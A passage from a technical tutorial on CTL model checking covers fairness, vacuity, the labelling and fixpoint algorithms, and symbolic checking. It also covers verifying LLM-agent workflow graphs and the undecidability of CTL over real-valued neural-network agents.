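Clarke and colleagues therefore kept the formulas of CTL and changed what the quantifiers mean. In their *fair CTL*, the model includes a list of conditions, and a path is fair if each condition holds infinitely often along it. A then means "on all fair paths" and E means "on at least one fair path". NuSMV uses the same method, with users listing the conditions in FAIRNESS declarations, separately from the formulas. The logic in *Monadic second order logic as the model companion of temporal logic* (2016) instead attaches the conditions to individual operators, so they can differ between parts of a formula.

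A list of conditions can express unconditional and weak fairness, but strong fairness needs pairs of conditions. A path is fair to a pair if the second condition is true infinitely often whenever the first is. For robot 1 and the doorway, the pair is (w1 ∧ ¬c2, c1). With this pair and the matching one for robot 2, AG(w1 → AF c1) becomes true. Robot 1 can wait forever only if the system keeps repeating wn, ww, wc, and any path that does so is now unfair.

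Considering only fair paths makes A easier to satisfy and E harder. For instance, a witness for EF goal must be the start of some fair path. If the fairness conditions are so strict that no path is fair, every formula that begins with A is true, including AG false.

Clarke and colleagues needed a fairness assumption to verify the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable line and uses an extra bit to recognise duplicates. They checked a 251-state model against three formulas, which required that sending and receiving strictly alternate and that the receiver gets the bit that was sent. All three failed at first, because the line could lose or garble the same message every time. All three held when the researchers considered only paths on which the initial state occurs infinitely often. This assumption already guarantees that the protocol never gets stuck permanently,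 so what the result adds is that messages arrive in the right order and with the right content.

An unfair counterexample can also point to a flaw in the design. The doorway rules ignore which robot arrived first. If we split ww into two states, one for each order of arrival, and let only the first robot to arrive go in, the model has nine states. AG(w1 → AF c1) is then true without any fairness assumption, since robot 2 can overtake robot 1 at most once. Clarke and colleagues likewise verify this formula for a simple two-process system without assuming fairness. Researchers are still studying how much to assume when verifying algorithms of this kind. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms* (van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck, 2025) uses an assumption called justness, which is weaker than weak fairness, to eliminate spurious counterexamples.

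### Common mistakes

It is easy to write EF where AF is meant, because "a waiting robot can get through the door" might mean that it has a chance or that it can count on getting through. AG(w1 → EF c1) expresses the first meaning and passes, so someone who intended the second would conclude that the doorway rules are fine. Negation leads to a similar mistake. "The system never reaches a bad state" is ¬EF bad, while ¬AF bad only means that reaching one is not inevitable. For example, ¬AF c1 is true at nn, although robot 1 can be inside two steps later. Dwyer and colleagues found about ten specifications in their sample that were clearly wrong, either because the formula did not match its prose description or because it made no sense. There were probably more, since a plausible formula with no description would not have looked wrong.

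A response requirement can hold vacuously, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) gives the example of AG(req → AF grant), "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true in any system that never sends a request. If a modelling error kept both robots in nn for ever, the doorway model would satisfy both its response requirement and its safety requirement. Checking EF req separately shows whether a request can ever occur. EF w1 is true in the doorway model, so the result for AG(w1 → EF c1) applies to a robot that can wait.

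Leaving out the AG has a similar effect. The formula w1 → AF c1 is true at nn because robot 1 is not waiting there, and it imposes no condition on later states. EF(w1 → c1) is also trivially true at nn, since nn itself satisfies the implication. The formula for "robot 1 can wait and then get in" is EF(w1 ∧ EF c1).

*Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* also proposes a stricter test, in which every part of a formula must affect its truth value in the system. AG(w1 → AF(c1 ∨ c2)) fails this test in the doorway model. Robot 1 does sometimes wait, but one of the robots eventually goes in from every state, so the formula would stay true with any other condition in place of w1. Failing the test does not always mean that something is wrong, and Ben-David, Copty and colleagues report in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

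It is a mistake to check a formula at only some of the initial states, because a system satisfies a formula only if it is true at all of them. The doorway model has one initial state, nn, but suppose the system could also start in cn, with robot 1 already inside. The requirement that robot 2 can be the first to go in, E[¬c1 U c2], is true at nn but false at cn, so the system fails it. The E requires only one suitable path, but each initial state must have its own. If an aircraft may start at any altitude in some range, EF goal requires a path to the goal from each of those altitudes.

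A system with several initial states can also fail both a formula and its negation. AF c1 is true at cn, where robot 1 is already inside, and false at nn, so a system that can start in either state satisfies neither AF c1 nor ¬AF c1. A checker's rejection of φ therefore does not imply that the system satisfies ¬φ.

At wn, the formula EF c1 means that some combination of choices, by the agents and the environment together, leads to a state where robot 1 is inside. It doesn't mean that robot 1 is able to get in. In the doorway model, robot 1 makes no choices. It gets in if the environment gives it the turn, and it can't do anything to bring that about.

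The same is true in the frozen lake, where the agent does pick a direction. Suppose the agent is on the middle tile, with the goal directly below it, and chooses to go right. EF goal is true because the agent may slip downwards by chance, even though it chose another direction. When a neural network controls the agent, all the branching comes from the environment, so EF goal means only that the environment could respond in a way that leads to the goal.

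The formula `AF goal` is too strong to express ability. A robot that is free to enter an empty room or stay outside is able to enter, yet `AF inside` is false because the robot may choose to stay outside. An agent is able to reach a goal if it has some way of acting that reaches it whatever the other agents do. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, has quantifiers for this.

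## Checking CTL formulas on finite models

The standard way to check a CTL formula on a finite model is the *labelling algorithm*, which Clarke and colleagues published in 1986. The model specifies where each atom is true. The algorithm takes the subformulas from shortest to longest and labels every state where the current one is true. When it reaches AF p, the states where p is true are already labelled, so it can treat p like an atom however complicated p is. The system satisfies the whole formula if every initial state is labelled with it.

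For the response requirement AG(w1 → AF c1) in the doorway model, with the implication written as ¬w1 ∨ AF c1, the algorithm makes six passes:

| Subformula | States that receive the label |
|---|---|
| w1 | wn, ww, wc |
| c1 | cn, cw |
| ¬w1 | nn, nw, cn, nc, cw |
| AF c1 | cn, cw |
| ¬w1 ∨ AF c1 | nn, nw, cn, nc, cw |
| AG(¬w1 ∨ AF c1) | none |

The initial state nn has no label for the full formula, so the requirement fails.

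This method depends on CTL's pairing rule, which ensures that every subformula is true or false at a state, so labels on states can record it. In A(F c1 ∧ F c2), F c1 is true or false only of a path, so state labels cannot record it. Clarke and colleagues prove that checking becomes NP-hard even in CTL⁺, the mildly relaxed language described earlier, so a fast algorithm for all inputs is unlikely to exist.

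### Temporal operators as fixpoints

Labels for "not" and "and" are easy to work out, and EX p needs one look at each state's successors. The other temporal operators concern infinitely many steps, and the algorithm handles them through the expansion laws, read as equations between sets of states. A solution of such an equation is called a *fixpoint*, because applying the right-hand side to it gives the same set back. With μ for the smallest fixpoint and ν for the largest,

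$$\mathrm{EF}\,p = \mu Z.\,(p \lor \mathrm{EX}\,Z), \qquad \mathrm{AF}\,p = \mu Z.\,(p \lor \mathrm{AX}\,Z), \qquad \mathrm{EG}\,p = \nu Z.\,(p \land \mathrm{EX}\,Z).$$

In the pseudocode below, S is the set of all states, some(Z) is the set of states with at least one successor in Z, and all(Z) is the set of states whose successors are all in Z.

```
check(φ):                  # returns the states where φ is true
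    atom p:   return the states labelled p
    ¬p:       return S minus check(p)
    p ∧ q:    return check(p) ∩ check(q)
    EX p:     return some(check(p))
    EF p:     return grow(check(p), some)
    AF p:     return grow(check(p), all)
    EG p:     return shrink(check(p))

grow(P, pre):              # least fixpoint
    Z := empty set
    repeat
        old := Z
        Z := P ∪ pre(old)
    until Z = old
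    return Z

shrink(P):                 # greatest fixpoint
    Z := S
    repeat
        old := Z
        Z := P ∩ some(old)
    until Z = old
    return Z
```

AX and AG follow from the dualities. The same growing loop computes E[p U q] with the line Z := Q ∪ (P ∩ some(old)), where P and Q are the sets of states that satisfy p and q. For A[p U q], all(old) replaces some(old).

After the first round of grow, Z contains the states where p, an atom or subformula, is true. After round $i$, Z contains the states from which some path reaches p within $i-1$ steps for EF, and those from which every path does for AF. The loop for AF finds every state that satisfies AF p. If a state is outside Z when the loop stops, p is false there and at least one successor is also outside Z, since otherwise another round would have added the state. The same is true of that successor, and so on, which gives an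 infinite path on which p is never true.

The loop for EG p starts from all states and removes those where p is false. It then keeps removing states that have no successor left in the set. When it stops, every remaining state satisfies p and has a remaining successor, so from each one a path can stay in the set forever. Starting from the empty set would not work, because the empty set also solves the equation for EG p and the loop would stop immediately.

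### The doorway model, round by round

The atom c1 is true at cn and cw, so the sets computed for EF c1 and AF c1 both contain these two states after the first round of their loops.

| Round | Added for EF c1 | Total | Added for AF c1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cn, cw | 2 | cn, cw | 2 |
| 2 | wn, ww | 4 | none | 2 |
| 3 | nn, nw, wc | 7 | | |
| 4 | nc | 8 | | |

The second round for EF c1 adds wn, because cn is one of its successors, and ww, because cw is one of its successors. The third round adds the states that have wn or ww as a successor, and the fourth adds nc, which is three steps from a state with robot 1 inside. A fifth round adds nothing, so EF c1 is true at all eight states.

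The set for AF c1 gains no states in the second round. A state joins only if all its successors are already in the set, but wn also leads to ww, and ww also leads to wc. The loop therefore stops with the set {cn, cw}. AF c1 is false at all three states where robot 1 is waiting, so the response requirement fails.

The complementary set, EG ¬c1, contains the other six states. A checker can build a counterexample path by always moving to a successor inside this set. From wn the only such successor is ww, from ww it is wc, and from wc it is wn again, so robot 1 waits for ever on this loop.

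The result is different in the nine-state version of the model, in which the first robot to arrive goes in first. This version has two copies of ww, "ww, robot 1 first" and "ww, robot 2 first". The set for AF c1 again starts with cn and cw. The next round adds "ww, robot 1 first", which leads only to cw, and the three rounds after that add wn, wc and "ww, robot 2 first", in that order. The set stops growing at six states, which include all four where robot 1 is waiting, so the response requirement is true. The three states left out, nn, nw and nc, form the loop on which robot 1 never starts waiting.

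Fairness assumptions require an extra step. Any path in a finite model eventually stays inside one *strongly connected component*, a group of states that can all reach one another. Clarke and colleagues look for components that contain at least one state for each fairness condition. To check EG ¬c1 on fair paths of the original doorway model, their algorithm deletes cn and cw and finds two components among the remaining states. Robot 1 never starts waiting in {nn, nw, nc}, and it waits for ever in {wn, ww, wc}. If the user adds the condition that robot 1 is infinitely often not waiting, only {nn, nw, nc} is fair. No path from wn, ww or wc reaches it without robot 1 going in, so the response requirement becomes true. (This condition comes close to assuming the answer, since a waiting robot can stop waiting only by going in.)

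### Running time and the need for finitely many states

The loops in the pseudocode are easy to follow but can be slow, because each round may examine every transition and there may be as many rounds as states. Clarke and colleagues avoid the repetition. For E[p U q], which includes EF, their program searches backwards from the states where q is true and uses each transition once. For A[p U q], which includes AF, it explores forwards from each state that it has not yet visited. If the search returns to a state that it is still exploring, it has found a loop on which q never becomes true, so the formula is false at every state on the way there. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions, and the total running time is

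$$O\big(|\varphi| \cdot (|S| + |T|)\big),$$

where $|\varphi|$ is the number of atoms and operators in the formula, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|T|$ is the number of transitions. For the response requirement in the doorway model, these numbers are 6, 8 and 14. Checking with fairness multiplies the time by the number of conditions.

The test "until Z = old" relies on the model being finite. Z only grows in one loop and only shrinks in the other, so with finitely many states it can change only finitely often, and the loop must stop. In an infinite model the loop may run forever. For example, suppose a counter starts at any whole number and goes down by one at each step until it reaches 0, where it stays. EF(counter = 0) is true at every state, but after round $i$ Z contains only the numbers from 0 to $i-1$, so every round adds another number and the loop never stops. The same problem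 arises in systems with real-valued states.

### State explosion

Running time grows in proportion to the size of the model, which grows very quickly with the number of agents. If each of $n$ agents has $m$ local states, there can be up to $m^n$ global states, multiplied by the number of environment states if the environment holds information that the agents' local states don't. This is the *state explosion problem*. The doorway rules exclude every combination with two robots inside, which leaves $2^n + n2^{n-1}$ states out of $3^n$. The number of remaining states still more than doubles with each new robot, and a hundred robots would give about $6 \times 10^{31}$ states. In 1986 Clarke and colleagues recommended their method for systems with no more than a few thousand global states.

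*Symbolic* model checking avoids listing the states. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) describes a general version and reports checking models with more than $10^{20}$ states, when methods that listed states had reached at most $10^8$. The method encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states by a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart that tests one bit at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram stores identical parts only once.

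Suppose each robot in the doorway model has one bit for "inside" and one for "waiting". If the diagram tests the robots one after another, it only has to record whether an earlier robot is inside. It can then represent the set of permitted states for $n$ robots with $3n - 1$ tests. For twenty robots, 59 tests represent about 11.5 million states.

The fixpoint loops stay the same, but each step now operates on diagrams. To find some(Z), the checker combines the diagram for Z with one for the transition relation and then removes the bits that describe the next state. The stopping test also takes little computation, because two equal sets have the same diagram when the bit order is fixed.

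The savings depend on how regular the system is and on the order in which the bits are tested. Testing all twenty "inside" bits before any "waiting" bit raises the number of tests from 59 to 230, because the diagram must then record which robot is inside. Other sets need enormous diagrams, and Burch and colleagues note that the method does not prevent state explosion in every case.

### MCMAS

*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a symbolic model checker for multi-agent systems. The tool's input language closely follows interpreted systems. For each agent, the user specifies the local states, the actions, the protocol and the rule for how all agents' actions change its local state. MCMAS combines these descriptions into a set of reachable global states, which is finite because every agent has finitely many local states. It keeps a separate transition relation for each agent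 because building a single diagram for the whole system can be slow.

MCMAS checks CTL formulas, formulas about what agents know, and alternating-time temporal logic formulas about what groups of agents can bring about. It can also test whether every state has a successor by checking the formula EG true, which is false at any state where no infinite path begins.

The order of the bits can greatly affect how long a symbolic check takes. In one published test, MCMAS was used to find a winning order for a general who races his horses against a king's faster ones. With 35 horses, the fastest of four bit orderings took 525 seconds. With 40 horses, the same bit ordering had not finished after 24 hours, while another took 224 seconds. Lomuscio and colleagues attribute the shorter time on the larger problem to its more regular structure. The number of states alone therefore does not reliably predict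 whether a symbolic check will finish.

### Workflows of language-model agents

Some software agents built on large language models can also be treated as finite transition systems, if the check ignores the text the language model produces. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI represent an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as calling the language model, using a tool, choosing a route or waiting for human approval, and the edges show which steps can come next. Where the route depends on the language model's output, a checker treats every outgoing edge as possible, just as it allows either robot to take the next turn in the doorway model.

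Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) present Agentproof, a tool that extracts these graphs automatically from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, so developers don't have to write a model by hand. They estimate that an email workflow with eight nodes would take about 60 lines to describe for SPIN, an LTL model checker. In a faulty version of that workflow, one step drafts replies to ordinary emails, but the developer has forgotten to connect it to the step that sends them. Replies to urgent emails go out, while replies to ordinary ones silently stop at the draft. Testing reveals the fault only if someone tries an ordinary email, but Agentproof finds the dead end in the graph and prints the path to it.

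Agentproof does not use CTL. It runs six checks on the graph:

- The entry leads to every exit.
- Every node that a run can reach has a path to some exit.
- Only exits lack outgoing edges.
- All edges out of a routing node carry the label "conditional".
- The graph contains a human approval step, if the user requires one.
- Every tool node names its tools.

Some of these checks correspond to CTL formulas once each exit has a transition to itself. The check that every reachable node has a path to an exit is written AG EF exit, the recoverability pattern. An optional check, written ¬E[¬human U sensitive], requires human approval on every path to a sensitive tool.

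Agentproof offers seven kinds of formula for rules about the order of events, all from a part of LTL that expresses safety properties. It turns each rule into a finite automaton, which reads events one at a time, and searches all combinations of a graph node and an automaton state for a violation. This search checks only safety, even when the rule looks like a response requirement. For example, the automaton for "a human review follows every draft" detects a violation only if a second draft occurs before any review. A run that drafts one email and ends without a review passes, although most people would read the rule as forbidding it.

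Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no run could reach, one had wrongly labelled routing edges and one had a tool node with no tools. Ten lacked a human approval step that the test required, though in some of these the work was arguably too low-risk to need one. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included mistakes, so the results show what the tool can detect but not how common such defects are.

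Checking 15 ordering rules on the graphs revealed every violation found in ten random runs of each workflow, plus a missing review that none of those runs had reached. The structural checks took 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes. State explosion is hardly an issue at these sizes because each graph describes a whole workflow directly instead of combining many agents with their own local states.

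Other work checks a single plan that a language model has proposed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety for these agents. It defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions and allows safety properties in LTL, CTL or a probabilistic version of CTL, read over finite sequences. A single plan has no branches, so CTL's quantifiers A and E mean the same thing and add nothing. They become useful when the model being checked includes several possible responses from tools, users or other agents.

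Writing the specification may be harder than checking a model against it. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, language models got the meaning right in only 25% to 34% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language. A checker can give a correct answer about a mistranslated requirement, and the user may have no reason to doubt the answer.

A graph can contain paths that the running program never takes, because the conditions on its edges rule them out. This affects A and E differently. If no path in the graph reaches a forbidden tool, no run does either, as long as the extracted graph is accurate and does not change while the agent runs. But a path to an exit may depend on a condition that is never met, so AG EF exit can be true of the graph while the agent repeats the same steps forever.

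These checks prove nothing about the content of the language model's outputs. Agentproof can show that every path to the "send" step passes through a review step, but the email may still be false or abusive, and the reviewer may approve it without reading it. Xavier and colleagues leave such problems to filters that examine the text while the agent runs.

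## Atoms over real numbers and the undecidability of unbounded CTL

The labelling in the doorway model lists the states where each atom is true, which is impossible when there are infinitely many real-valued states. Akintunde and colleagues therefore use atoms that a program can evaluate by arithmetic. Let $(d)$ stand for the $d$-th component of the state. An atom has one of the forms

$$c_1(d_1) + \cdots + c_l(d_l) < c \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_1(d_1) + \cdots + c_l(d_l) > c,$$

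where $c_1, \ldots, c_l$ and $c$ are fixed real numbers. If the first component is an altitude in feet, (1) > 100 means that the altitude is above 100 feet. The atom (1) − (2) > 0 means that the first component is larger than the second.

To evaluate an atom at a state, we substitute the state's components into the inequality and check whether it holds, so the result is either true or false. The atom (1) > 100 is true at an altitude of 100.01 and also at 30,000, regardless of the margin. Signal temporal logic, covered later, does measure the margin. At exactly 100 the atom is false because the inequality is strict. The restriction to strict inequalities comes from the constraint solvers used for bounded formulas.

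### Writing conditions as linear inequalities

Two atoms joined by "and" give an interval: (1) > 0 ∧ (1) < 1 means that the first component lies strictly between 0 and 1. A limit on an absolute value may need "or". In an aircraft example from Akintunde and colleagues, the first component $h$ is the altitude of another aircraft relative to the agent's own, so it is negative when the other aircraft is lower. The two are safely apart when $|h|$ is above 100 feet, which becomes

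$$(1) > 100 \ \lor\ (1) < -100.$$

With ∧ in place of ∨, no state would satisfy the formula.

In the frozen lake example, the agent stands on one of nine tiles, and each state has one component per tile. The component for the agent's tile is 1 and the others are 0. The goal is tile 9, so "the agent is at the goal" is (9) > 0.9. The holes are tiles 3 and 7, so "the agent is not in a hole" is (3) < 0.1 ∧ (7) < 0.1. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 would separate the two possible values. The aircraft example instead uses a single component, the fourth, for the last instruction given to the pilot, numbered from 1 to 9, so "the last instruction was number 5" is (4) > 4.5 ∧ (4) < 5.5.

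Euclidean distance is harder to express with linear atoms. An agent at $(x, y)$ is within 0.1 of a landmark at $(a, b)$ if $(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 < 0.01$, which is not linear. Each atom divides the plane along a straight line, so a finite combination of atoms can describe a polygon but not a disc. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks whether agents reach landmarks in a plane and measures distance as $|x-a| + |y-b|$. The points within 0.1 of a landmark then form a diamond, which four linear inequalities can describe.

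The diamond lies inside the disc of radius 0.1. An agent 0.06 to the right of the landmark and 0.06 above it is about 0.085 away in a straight line, but it is outside the diamond because the two offsets add up to 0.12. This error is safe for a goal, since any agent that reaches the diamond has also reached the disc. For an obstacle, the polygon has to contain the disc, so that any agent outside the polygon is also outside the disc. A closer fit needs more atoms. A regular 16-sided polygon drawn inside a disc comes within 2% of the radius in every direction.

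### A controller with one real-valued state

A small example will show how these atoms behave along a run. Let $x$ be the water level in a tank, in metres. At each step the agent drains whatever is above 1 metre, and then rain adds either half a metre or nothing:

$$x' = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + d, \qquad d \in \{0,\ 0.5\}.$$

The initial level may be any number in [0, 1]. The agent is a network with one inner node, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. The environment chooses $d$, so the branching factor is 2. Since $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is the smaller of $x$ and 1, each step cuts the level to at most 1 and then adds $d$. For instance, rain raises a level of 0.8 to 1.3. At the next step the agent drains 0.3, and if it rains again the level becomes 1.5.

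| Values of d | Level at steps 0 to 4 | (1) > 1 is true at | (1) > 1.4 is true at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1, 1 | steps 1 and 2 | step 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | no step | no step |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5, 1.5 | steps 2, 3 and 4 | steps 3 and 4 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | step 4 | step 4 |

In the first run the level is exactly 1 at steps 3 and 4, and (1) > 1 is false there.

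### CTL over the reals

*CTL over the reals* is ordinary CTL with these inequalities as its atoms. Akintunde and colleagues define it by the grammar

$$\varphi ::= \alpha \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \lor \varphi \mid \mathrm{AX}\,\varphi \mid \mathrm{AF}\,\varphi \mid \mathrm{E}[\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\varphi],$$

where α is an atom. The other operators follow from the dualities given earlier, and all of them keep their meanings. Negation makes it possible to write an equation even though the atoms are strict: ¬((1) < 1) ∧ ¬((1) > 1) means that the first component is exactly 1.

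In the tank, AG((1) < 1.6) is true, because the level starts at 1 or below and each step leaves it at 1.5 or below. EF((1) > 1.4) is also true, since three steps of rain bring any initial level to 1.5. AF((1) > 1.4) is false because it may never rain.

The loop that computes EF on finite models can still work here if it represents sets of states by inequalities instead of listing them. For EF((1) > 1.4), with levels from 0 to 1.5, the first round gives all levels above 1.4. The second gives all levels above 0.9, because rain raises any level above 0.9 to one above 1.4. The third gives all levels above 0.4, and the fourth gives every level. The fifth adds nothing, so the loop stops.

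In other systems the loop never stops, as with the counter that goes down by one at each step. Suppose the level instead doubles at each step, up to a maximum of 1, so that $x' = \min(2x, 1)$. Successive rounds for EF((1) > 0.9) then give the levels above 0.9, above 0.45, above 0.225 and so on, even though the formula is simply true at every level above 0 and false at 0.

A better program might recognise this pattern and stop. But Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking CTL over the reals is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm stops with the correct answer in every case. This holds even when the environment is deterministic and the formula requires only that the system eventually reaches some region.

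### Storing a tape in two numbers

The proof uses *Turing machines*, a simple model of computation that can carry out any algorithm. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite number of control states. Here each cell holds 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means blank, and the tape has a first cell but no last one. At each step, the control state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, whether the head moves left or right, and which control state comes next. The machine accepts its input if it enters an accepting state. Determining whether a given machine accepts a given input is called the *halting problem*, and by a classic theorem, no algorithm can solve it for every machine and every input.

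For any machine and input, one can build an agent and environment that imitate the machine step by step. An algorithm that could check every formula on every such system would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Four real numbers are enough to record everything about the machine at one moment:

$$(q,\ l,\ a,\ r).$$

Here $q$ is the number of the control state and $a$ is the symbol under the head. The decimal digits of $l$ are the symbols to the left of the head, starting with the nearest, and those of $r$ are the symbols to its right, also starting with the nearest. Suppose the machine is in control state 1 and the tape reads

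$$1\quad 2\quad [1]\quad 2\quad 0\quad 1$$

followed by blanks, with the head over the cell in brackets. Going left from the head, the symbols are 2 and 1, so $l = 0.21$. Going right, they are 2, 0 and 1, so $r = 0.201$. The state of the system is (1, 0.21, 1, 0.201).

When the head moves right, the symbol just written becomes the nearest one on the left, and the nearest symbol on the right moves under the head. To put a digit $b$ in front of the digits of $l$, we compute $(b + l)/10$. To remove the first digit of $r$, we multiply by 10 and separate the whole number from the rest. With ⌊10r⌋ for the whole-number part of $10r$, a step that writes $b$, moves right and enters control state $q'$ gives

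$$(q,\ l,\ a,\ r)\ \longrightarrow\ \left(q',\ \frac{b + l}{10},\ \lfloor 10r \rfloor,\ 10r - \lfloor 10r \rfloor\right).$$

A step to the left does the same with $l$ and $r$ exchanged:

$$(q,\ l,\ a,\ r)\ \longrightarrow\ \left(q',\ 10l - \lfloor 10l \rfloor,\ \lfloor 10l \rfloor,\ \frac{b + r}{10}\right).$$

Suppose that when the machine reads 1 in control state 1, it writes 2, moves right and enters control state 3. The new left number is (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221. Multiplying 0.201 by 10 gives 2.01, so 2 moves under the head and 0.01 remains on the right. Suppose next that when the machine reads 2 in control state 3, it writes 0, moves left and returns to control state 1. The table shows both steps.

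| | Tape | q | l | a | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 [1] 2 0 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.201 |
| After the move right | 1 2 2 [2] 0 1 | 3 | 0.221 | 2 | 0.01 |
| After the move left | 1 2 [2] 0 0 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.001 |

These updates are piecewise-linear. Once we know the control state, the symbol under the head and the digit to remove, the whole-number part is a constant, so the update only multiplies by 10 or 1/10 and adds constants. A machine with $k$ control states has at most $9k$ such cases, because there are three possible symbols and three digits for each control state.

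The environment can do all this work while the agent's network outputs the same number at every step. When the machine accepts, the environment keeps the state unchanged for ever, so that every state has a successor. There is one initial state, with the input on the tape and the head over its first cell. If the accepting control state has the highest number, $k$, the machine accepts exactly when the system satisfies

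$$\mathrm{EF}\big((1) > k - 1\big).$$

This completes the proof, since an algorithm that could check this formula for every such system would solve the halting problem.

Akintunde and colleagues state their theorem for AF, although this proof uses EF. The two are equivalent here because every state has exactly one successor, so only one path starts at the initial state. Akintunde and colleagues use AF directly in their earlier conference paper, where they only sketch the argument. Safety is undecidable too, because AG((1) < k) is true exactly when the machine never accepts.

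The agent, rather than the environment, can also simulate the machine. It computes the machine's entire next configuration as its action, and the environment adopts that action as its next state. The agent has no memory of its own, but its network receives each output as input at the next step, and this loop serves as memory.

### A disputed step in the proof

Moving the work to the agent raises a difficulty, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, while ⌊x⌋ jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and from 1 to 2 at x = 2. Akintunde and colleagues describe a small ReLU network that they claim computes ⌊x⌋ for every x from 0 up to 3. Hosseini and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, call this construction incorrect because a continuous function cannot make these jumps.

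The objection is right about the claim but does not undermine the theorem. The network only has to be correct for numbers that can occur during the simulation. Since every digit is 0, 1 or 2, the number $10r$ always lies in [0, 0.3), [1, 1.3) or [2, 2.3). Between these intervals there are gaps, where a continuous function has room to climb from one whole number to the next. For instance,

$$2 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 1)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 4)\big)$$

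equals ⌊x⌋ on all three intervals. At x = 2.01, both inner ReLUs are greater than 1, both outer ones are 0, and the result is 2. At x = 1.5 the formula gives 1.5 instead of 1, but the simulation never produces that number. The version in which the environment does the work doesn't need this repair, because a piecewise-linear transition function may jump between its pieces.

Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems*, use gaps for a similar purpose. They encode choices of 0 or 1 as the digits 1 and 4 in base 5, and the gaps between these encodings let them use continuous functions throughout.

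Hosseini and colleagues also prove undecidability for LTL with real-valued atoms. They start from the known result that *recurrent* networks, which carry numbers from one step to the next, can simulate Turing machines. Their system has a single agent with such a network and an environment that copies the agent's action.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem rules out only algorithms that work for every system. We can still settle particular cases, as with AG((1) < 1.6) in the tank. A program may also give correct answers for some systems and "unknown" for the rest. Hosseini and colleagues, who proved the general problem undecidable, build programs of this kind for unbounded specifications.

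If the machine accepts, a program that simulates it will detect this after finitely many steps, but if it never accepts, the simulation runs forever without establishing that. A search can therefore eventually find a safety violation if there is one, but no method can prove every safe system safe.

The problem can remain undecidable even for a single fixed system. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. If we build the system from one of these, no algorithm gives the right answer for every initial state, even though the transition function and the formula never change. *Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey, describes a similar result: for a certain fixed neural network that feeds its output back as its input, no algorithm can determine from the starting values whether all of them will eventually be 0.

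The proof above uses four components, but two are enough. Bazille and colleagues cite proofs that, even for continuous piecewise-linear functions of two variables, it is undecidable whether some state in an initial region ever reaches a target region, and also whether every state does. The general problem is hard because of the switching between pieces. If every step applies the same linear function plus a constant, an algorithm can decide whether one given point ever reaches another, in any number of dimensions.

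Even with one component, nobody knows whether an algorithm can determine, for every loop of a simple form, whether it ever reaches a given target number. These loops keep a number $x$ within an interval and repeatedly replace it with $a_1x + b_1$ if $x$ is below some threshold and with $a_2x + b_2$ otherwise. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) gives an algorithm for the case where two different numbers never lead to the same next number.

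Other cases are easy, such as when a path that leaves a piece can never return to it. An algorithm can then deal with the pieces one at a time. The tank is like this if it rains at every step, because once the level reaches 1, it never falls below 1 again.

### Exact numbers and finite precision

The simulation needs unlimited precision. Each number has finitely many digits, but there is no limit on how many, because the machine may use ever more of its tape. Removing a digit also multiplies the remainder, and any error in it, by 10, so an error in the tenth decimal place reaches the first after nine removals.

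Deployed networks use finite-precision numbers. A standard double-precision number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, so it can encode only a short stretch of tape on each side of the head. A system with four such numbers has at most $2^{256}$ states, or about $10^{77}$. The labelling algorithm would therefore eventually terminate, but going through that many states one by one would take too long to be practical.

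Bazille and colleagues study a version of the problem in which the system rounds every component down to a multiple of $2^{-n}$ after each step. With components between 0 and 1, this leaves finitely many states, so reachability becomes decidable. It is PSPACE-complete in two or more dimensions, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, so large instances can still be infeasible.

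Because of rounding, the system an engineer checks may also differ slightly from the one that runs. Akintunde and colleagues define their systems over exact real numbers, but their software uses double precision, and by default its solver accepts a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by no more than $10^{-6}$. If a requirement holds or fails by a smaller margin than that, the software's answer may be wrong.

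Limiting the number of steps also makes the problem decidable, and it works with exact real numbers. Bazille and colleagues prove that, for continuous piecewise-linear functions in two or more dimensions, it is NP-complete to determine whether some state in an initial region reaches a target region within a given number of steps. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The simulated Turing machine no longer makes the problem undecidable, because running it for 50 steps, for example, shows whether it accepts within 50 steps.

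## Bounded CTL: operators with a step limit

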